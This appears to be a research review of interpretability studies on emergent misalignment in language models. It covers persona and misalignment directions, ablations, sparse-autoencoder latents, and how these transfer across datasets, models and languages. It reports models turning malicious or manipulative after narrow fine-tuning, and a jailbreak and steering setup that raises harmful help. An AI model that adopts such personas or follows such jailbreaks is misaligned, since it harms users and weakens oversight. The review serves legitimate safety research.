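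The effect of removing the directions also depends on when it is done. When Nadaf removed them from a model that was already misaligned, the rate of misaligned answers fell only from 27.9 to 17.7 percent. Either the model has other ways of producing them once it has learned to, or removing the directions is a weaker intervention at that stage.

All of these results come from one researcher's work on one model, though Nadaf cites an experiment by Lyndon Drake and Zandi Eberstadt in which the same kind of removal reduced misalignment in models of two other sizes.

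### Topic, tone and general harmfulness

Topic now seems the least likely of the rival explanations, at least if it means a field such as finance or medicine. Nadaf's persona directions overlap across four unrelated fields and hardly overlap with the topic core. Kassem and colleagues found that steering with the main latent from a model trained on bad medical advice often produced risky financial suggestions instead of medical ones. But the persona directions could still represent danger as a topic, because the instructions to be reckless mention danger and the topic contrasts may not.

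Another of Nadaf's experiments adds little to the case for a persona. It kept the topic constant by using identical insecure code, presented either as an ordinary answer or as teaching material. The first training step increased the model's preference for misaligned answers more with the ordinary version than with the teaching version, but the difference was only about 7 percent of the effect they had in common. After full training, the models trained on the teaching version gave at least as many misaligned answers as those trained on the ordinary version.

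Tone may still explain part of the agreement, even though Nadaf's directions can't reflect differences in how the answers are written and most of the persona core lies outside the style core. Nadaf concedes that a different set of style contrasts could put the boundary between persona and style in a different place. Many of the latents that Wang and colleagues found track sarcasm, so the obvious contrasts to add are sarcastic versus sincere, or theatrical versus plain.

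Even a large overlap with sarcasm would be hard to interpret. Campbell and Fiske note that one researcher's unwanted influence on a test may be another's object of study, and Marsh and colleagues recommend treating both as potentially meaningful. A sneering tone may be part of what makes a character malicious, so removing every trace of it from a persona direction could remove part of the character.

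These studies do least to rule out general harmfulness as the explanation. Nadaf contrasted harmful writers with helpful ones, so a direction for harmfulness of any kind could pass all the tests. It could be the same in medicine and code and lie mostly outside style and topic, and removing it could prevent misalignment. Wang and colleagues found different kinds of misbehavior, which is evidence against a single scale of harmfulness, but these could also reflect several kinds of harm without any character behind them.

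To distinguish a character from general harmfulness, researchers need at least two characters who are about equally harmful in different ways, such as a patient manipulator and a daredevil who encourages dangerous stunts. They could then find a contrastive direction and a latent for each character and compare each direction with both latents. If the manipulator's direction matched the daredevil's latent as closely as it matched the manipulator's, general harmfulness would better describe what the two methods had found.

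## Whether the agreement holds across training data, models and languages

Most of the directions compared so far came from a single model, one kind of fine-tuning data and English text. Researchers have also applied the same method to different training data, models and languages. This tests the method's reliability, but it can miss errors that the method makes every time, just as a bathroom scale that reads two kilograms too high does so for everyone who steps on it. Comparing the results with those of another method tests whether they are artifacts.

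Nearly all the evidence about new training data, models and languages comes from studies that repeat one method. Agreement in these studies can't rule out errors that the method makes every time. Disagreement is more informative, because if a method finds a different direction for malice in every dataset, none of them can be the model's only direction for malice.

### Different training data

In *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned copies of one open model on different sets of bad advice. For each copy, they calculated a mean-difference direction, a contrastive direction between the misaligned model and the model it came from. According to Nadaf's summary in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, the directions from different datasets had cosine similarities above 0.8 in all but four layers.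 Nadaf's own figure for independently trained models of this kind is 0.90, compared with a chance level of 0.11.

When Soligo and colleagues then removed the layer-24 direction at every layer of one model, its rate of misaligned answers fell from 17 percent to 0.25 percent. Removing it only at layer 24 lowered the rate to 4 percent. Removing the same direction also eliminated 90 and 78 percent of the misalignment in two models trained on other data.

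Only the data changed, so the cosines test reliability. The ablations add evidence that copies trained on different data depend on much the same direction. The experiment shows that different datasets push one model in similar directions, but it doesn't show that different models share a direction, because every copy started from the same model. The datasets were also similar in form, with a user asking for advice and the model giving bad advice.

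In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) tested whether the agreement depends on that form by rewriting datasets in a different format while keeping the content. For example, in one dataset a user asks what kind of music the model likes, and it says it has a soft spot for out-of-tune recorder solos. In the rewritten version, the user asks for a function that returns the model's favorite kind of music, and the model writes one that returns the same sentence. These format changes lowered the rate of misaligned answers in every model and dataset they tested, by 52.5 percent on average.

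They also calculated mean-difference directions for models trained on these datasets. The table gives the average cosine across layers for Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct.

| Model | Training sets compared | What differs | Average cosine | Range across layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo | Medical and financial advice | Topic | 0.77 | 0.73 to 0.82 |
| Olmo | Medical advice and insecure code | Topic and format | −0.04 | −0.10 to 0.02 |
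| Olmo | Financial advice and insecure code | Topic and format | 0.18 | 0.09 to 0.37 |
| Qwen | Medical advice and unpopular tastes | Topic | 0.80 | 0.74 to 0.86 |
| Qwen | Medical advice and the same advice as code | Format | 0.46 | 0.36 to 0.63 |
| Qwen | Medical advice and unpopular tastes as code | Topic and format | −0.12 | −0.31 to −0.06 |

The directions differed more when the format changed than when the content did. The directions for dangerous medical advice and for a fondness for bad recorder music had a cosine of 0.80, though the two subjects have little in common. When the medical content stayed the same and only the format changed, the cosine was 0.46. This counts against reading the direction as a malicious character, because such a character should depend more on what the model says than on whether it says it in code.

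The models could still share a character. Suppose each direction is the sum of a malicious part of length 1 and a format part of length 2, and that the malicious part, the advice format and the code format are all at right angles. The directions from two advice datasets share both parts, so their cosine is 1. The directions from an advice dataset and a code dataset share only the malicious part, so their cosine is 1/5, or 0.2, even though both models became equally malicious. The value of 0.18 for financial advice and insecure code would be consistent with this example, but the two negative values would not, unless the format parts point in partly opposite directions. A sparse autoencoder could help because it might give the malicious part a separate latent, like the toxic persona latent in GPT-4o, which rose after training on both bad advice and insecure code.

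Li and colleagues trained an Olmo model on bad medical advice, and it gave misaligned answers 4.48 percent of the time. Removing the model's own misalignment direction at layer 32 lowered the rate to 1.30 percent, but removing the direction found in their insecure-code model raised it to 15.28 percent. They conclude that there may not be a single direction for emergent misalignment across all settings.

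The increase in misalignment shows that a direction from one model can be unsuitable for reducing misalignment in another, but the insecure-code direction v may still mean the same thing in the medical model. If the medical model's activations have a projection of −3 onto v, for example, removing that component adds 3v, which is the same as steering toward the insecure-code end. Misalignment would then rise because v leads to misalignment in both models. Checking the sign of the projections would show whether this happened, and adding v to the medical model would be a more direct test. The comparison also lacked a random direction as a control.

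Li and colleagues also argue from behavior that emergent misalignment is not a general evil persona. They measured how far each test prompt's activation in the original model lay from the average activation of the training prompts. After fine-tuning, models gave less evil answers to prompts that lay farther away, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. This pattern mostly disappeared when they instead told the original models to be evil. Across four models, the correlation averaged −0.08 under that instruction, compared with −0.75 after fine-tuning on insecure code.

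However, this average combines very different results from different models. In Olmo, the correlation was almost the same after fine-tuning (−0.65) as under the evil instruction (−0.66). A character learned from coding examples may also appear more often on prompts that resemble those examples, whereas an instruction to be evil accompanies every question.

Other work also suggests that format, or at least the task, matters. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) reports that misalignment spreads more easily to a new subject than to a new task. For instance, when tutoring in new subjects, models fine-tuned on bad tutoring misbehaved much more than models fine-tuned on bad critiques.

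Fine-tuning can also cause narrow misbehavior. Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, fine-tuned four models on answers that were harmless in context, such as advice on choosing farm animals by sex. The models then carried the habit over to people. On questions about gender equality, misaligned answers rose from at most 3.4 percent to between 29 and 51 percent, while scores on the usual test for emergent misalignment barely changed. Experiments on privacy and physical safety had similarly narrow effects. Bakman and colleagues explain that the original model represents the test questions much like the training questions, so fine-tuning shifts both in similar ways. The direction that Soligo and colleagues found is associated with broad misalignment, so something else probably causes these narrow habits.

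Soligo and colleagues can therefore still claim that a shared direction matters for behavior within one model, when the training data takes the form of ordinary conversation. Li and colleagues have shown that the direction doesn't extend to every dataset that causes emergent misalignment. Even within one model, it doesn't always predict behavior well. When they added random tokens to the end of a prompt, the correlation between the activation's projection onto it and the evilness of the answer ranged from −0.06 to 0.69, depending on the model. A direction fitted specifically to predict evilness had higher correlations, from 0.53 to 0.75.

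### Different models

Directions from different models belong to different spaces, so researchers can't take cosines between them. Lu and colleagues instead compared how the models arrange the same roles. For each model, they calculated the cosine between every role vector and a principal component, then correlated these lists of cosines between models. Suppose the ghost, bard, tutor and consultant have cosines of −0.8, −0.6, 0.5 and 0.9 in one model and −0.7, −0.7, 0.4 and 0.8 in another. The correlation between the two lists is above 0.99.

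The correlation for PC1 was above 0.92 for every pair of the three models. For PC2, it was 0.89 between Qwen and Llama but below 0.61 between Gemma and either of them. Gemma's PC2 runs from informal or creative roles to systematic ones. For PC3, the correlation was 0.56 between Qwen and Llama, and Gemma's PC3 was almost unrelated to theirs.

The later components may differ less than these numbers suggest. When roles vary almost equally along two axes, small changes in the data can swap or mix the corresponding components. If the variances are 1.00 and 0.98, for example, a few different responses could reverse their order, and PC2 in one model would then match PC3 in another. Comparing the space spanned by several components would avoid this problem. PC1 is less vulnerable if it explains much more of the variance than the next component.

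This again applies one method to new material. All three models played the same roles, followed instructions written by the same language model and answered the same questions. Each model wrote its own responses, so the agreement on PC1 doesn't come from identical text. But any competent model will make a ghost sound theatrical and a consultant sound businesslike. Researchers could check how much this matters by running the same analysis on word counts from the responses. If word counts alone put the roles in nearly the same order, the correlation of 0.92 would mostly show that the models write ghosts and consultants in similar ways.

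Agreement between a base model and its post-trained version is easier to study, because both have the same number of dimensions. Lu and colleagues found nearly identical components in the two versions of Gemma, but this is weak evidence because both sets of components came from the same responses. Their steering experiments on base models are also inconclusive because, as *Where is the Mind?* points out, they used an axis extracted from the post-trained models.

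The pretraining study by Moskvoretskii and colleagues is better evidence on this point, because the base model itself wrote the text used to extract its directions. Those directions steered the same traits after each of three successive stages of post-training, though the study does not show that the post-trained model's own directions are the same. The researchers also found qualitatively similar results in Apertus-8B, a multilingual model with different training data.

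The evidence from sparse autoencoders is more mixed. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* applied model diffing to four open models, each fine-tuned on subtly harmful medical, legal and security advice. In all four, the fine-tuning made latents for jailbreaks, sarcasm, manipulation and role-play more active, and latents for refusal, empathy and the assistant's identity less active. Of the 126 promising latents the researchers steered with, 25 produced coherent misaligned answers. The table shows the strongest latent in each model and the highest rate of misaligned answers after fine-tuning on any of the three kinds of advice.

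| Model | Strongest latent | Misaligned when steered | Misaligned after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | Harmful jailbreak persona | 62.08% | 35.00% |
| Gemma 2 9B | Prescriptive gender morality | 35.00% | 27.50% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Propagandistic praise | 24.58% | 27.08% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Machiavellian strategist | 16.25% | 26.67% |

The strongest latent in Gemma 3 resembles the toxic persona latent in GPT-4o. Both activate on jailbreaks that give the model a persona, and both make it talk like a villain. The strongest latents in the other three models have different descriptions, and even within Gemma 2, the top three latents produced different kinds of misbehavior. On the same prompt, one made the model demand worship, another made it lay down rules about gender, and the third made it call for collective action.

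These differences may not all come from the models. The dictionaries varied in size and in how they were trained, and a sparse dictionary can change a good deal even when only the random seed is different. The similarities also come partly from how the researchers searched, since they deliberately favored latents whose descriptions mentioned jailbreaks, manipulation or sarcasm. Most of the latents that shifted had nothing obvious to do with alignment.

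In another experiment from the same study, the researchers took web documents that strongly activated a Gemma 3 latent and used them as seeds for synthetic questions and answers. After fine-tuning on this data, Gemma 2 gave misaligned answers up to 10.83 percent of the time, compared with at most 7.08 percent for data based on one of its own latents. Data built from text that activates a harmful latent in one model can therefore cause misaligned behavior in another. To show that the latents correspond, researchers would need to run the same documents through both models and check whether the two latents are active on the same passages.

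Whether researchers can extract a contrastive direction at all also depends on the model. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* applied one pipeline to 53 traits in Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. The researchers sorted the traits into those the model already shows, those that steering can bring out and those that the pipeline can't handle. The two models matched on all nine traits for carrying out tasks, such as resourcefulness, and on almost all of the 17 traits for clinicians. But steering could bring out 16 of the 19 general traits in Qwen and only 7 in gpt-oss-20b.

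When told to be "evil", one of the general traits, gpt-oss-20b refused, so there were no responses to average. But a direction extracted from a fine-tuned version of the model made the original behave in evil ways, though some refusals still appeared in its written reasoning. A model can therefore respond to a persona direction that the standard method fails to find in it.

### Different languages

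In *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026) extracted the Assistant Axis from Qwen3-32B in 31 languages. They used 30 of Lu and colleagues' roles and 50 of their questions, and had a language model translate them. The English axis from this smaller set had a cosine similarity of 0.964 with the original axis, so using fewer roles and questions made little difference.

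The cosine between the English axis and the axis in another language averaged 0.743, ranging from 0.378 for Swahili to 0.911 for Spanish. The axes from two separate English runs had a cosine of 0.969, and those from two Swahili runs had a cosine of 0.886.

The repeated runs make it possible to estimate how much of the difference is random error. If each run finds a language's true axis plus some error, dividing the cosine between two languages by the square root of the product of their repeat-run cosines removes the effect of the error. For English and Swahili, this gives

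0.378 / √(0.969 × 0.886) ≈ 0.41

Random error therefore accounts for very little of the gap between the two languages. Systematic error could still contribute, because a poor Swahili translation could affect every run that used it.

Languages that are more common on the web generally had axes closer to the English one, with a rank correlation of 0.77. Part of this may come from how the model splits text into tokens. Languages for which Qwen uses more tokens per character tended to have axes less similar to the English one, and this correlation was even stronger, at −0.88. It remained after Yoo and colleagues accounted for web share. Since the method averages activations over tokens, an axis could change with how finely the model splits the text, even if the persona stays the same.

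Chinese is the clearest exception to the trend. It is common on the web, and Qwen's developer is Chinese, but the Chinese axis had a cosine of only 0.62 with the English one. Its average cosine with the other languages' axes was 0.51, while those axes averaged 0.79 with one another. Yoo and colleagues suggest that rules about politically sensitive subjects may have shaped the Chinese assistant, but they haven't tested this.

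The comparisons above all apply one method to new material, but Yoo and colleagues also used a second contrastive pipeline, adapted from Chen and colleagues. It contrasts the assistant with five roles from the far end of the Assistant Axis, so the two methods aren't fully independent. The table gives the average cosines for languages with large, medium and small shares of the web. The "second direction" is the one from the second pipeline.

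| Comparison | Large share | Medium share | Small share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Axis and English axis | 0.846 | 0.777 | 0.577 |
| Second direction and English second direction | 0.918 | 0.860 | 0.713 |
| Second direction and axis in the same language | 0.771 | 0.737 | 0.596 |
| Second direction and English axis | 0.725 | 0.687 | 0.604 |

The second pipeline also shows rarer languages differing more from English, so that trend isn't peculiar to one way of calculating the axis. The rest of the table does less well by Campbell and Fiske's standards. For languages with a large or medium share of the web, changing only the method lowers the cosine more than changing only the language.

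The table also provides little evidence that each language has its own assistant direction that both methods can find. If each language had one, the second direction should match its own language's axis clearly better than it matches the English one. The advantage is only about 0.05 for common languages and disappears for rare ones. Greater random error in the rare languages' axes could hide a small advantage, but probably not a large one.

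The languages could still share a style instead of a character. Yoo and colleagues looked for the sparse-autoencoder latents closest to each axis. A latent for explanatory, encyclopedic writing was among the top ten at the assistant end in 28 languages, and one for vivid, poetic language was among the top ten at the other end in 24. The only latent in all 31 lists at that other end marks years and dates, which is hard to connect with any character. A language model wrote these descriptions from mostly English passages, so they may not capture what the latents do in other languages.

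### Steering and measuring in another language

Although the axes differ, the English axis steers almost as well as a language's own. Yoo and colleagues gave Qwen harmful requests in nine languages, with a jailbreak telling it to play an amoral chatbot. Without steering, Qwen gave useful help with 51.1 percent of the requests. Steering toward the assistant lowered this to as little as 22.9 percent, and steering away raised it to as much as 57.7 percent. When they steered away from the assistant, a language's own axis increased harmful help by only 2.1 percentage points more than the English axis did. When they steered toward it, the differences between the two axes were mostly too small to distinguish from chance.

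The English axis is much less dependable for measurement. Activation capping does not change the default assistant in English, because its projection onto the axis lies above the threshold. In all 30 other languages, the default assistant's projection fell below that threshold, so capping would alter ordinary behavior as if it were drift, with the largest changes in the rarest languages.

Other directions also transfer across languages to some extent. Yoo and colleagues cite one study that found nearly parallel refusal directions in 14 languages, and another in which "evil" directions transferred better from common languages to rare ones than the other way around. Researchers can reuse the Assistant Axis across languages more safely than its threshold, which they need to set separately for each language.
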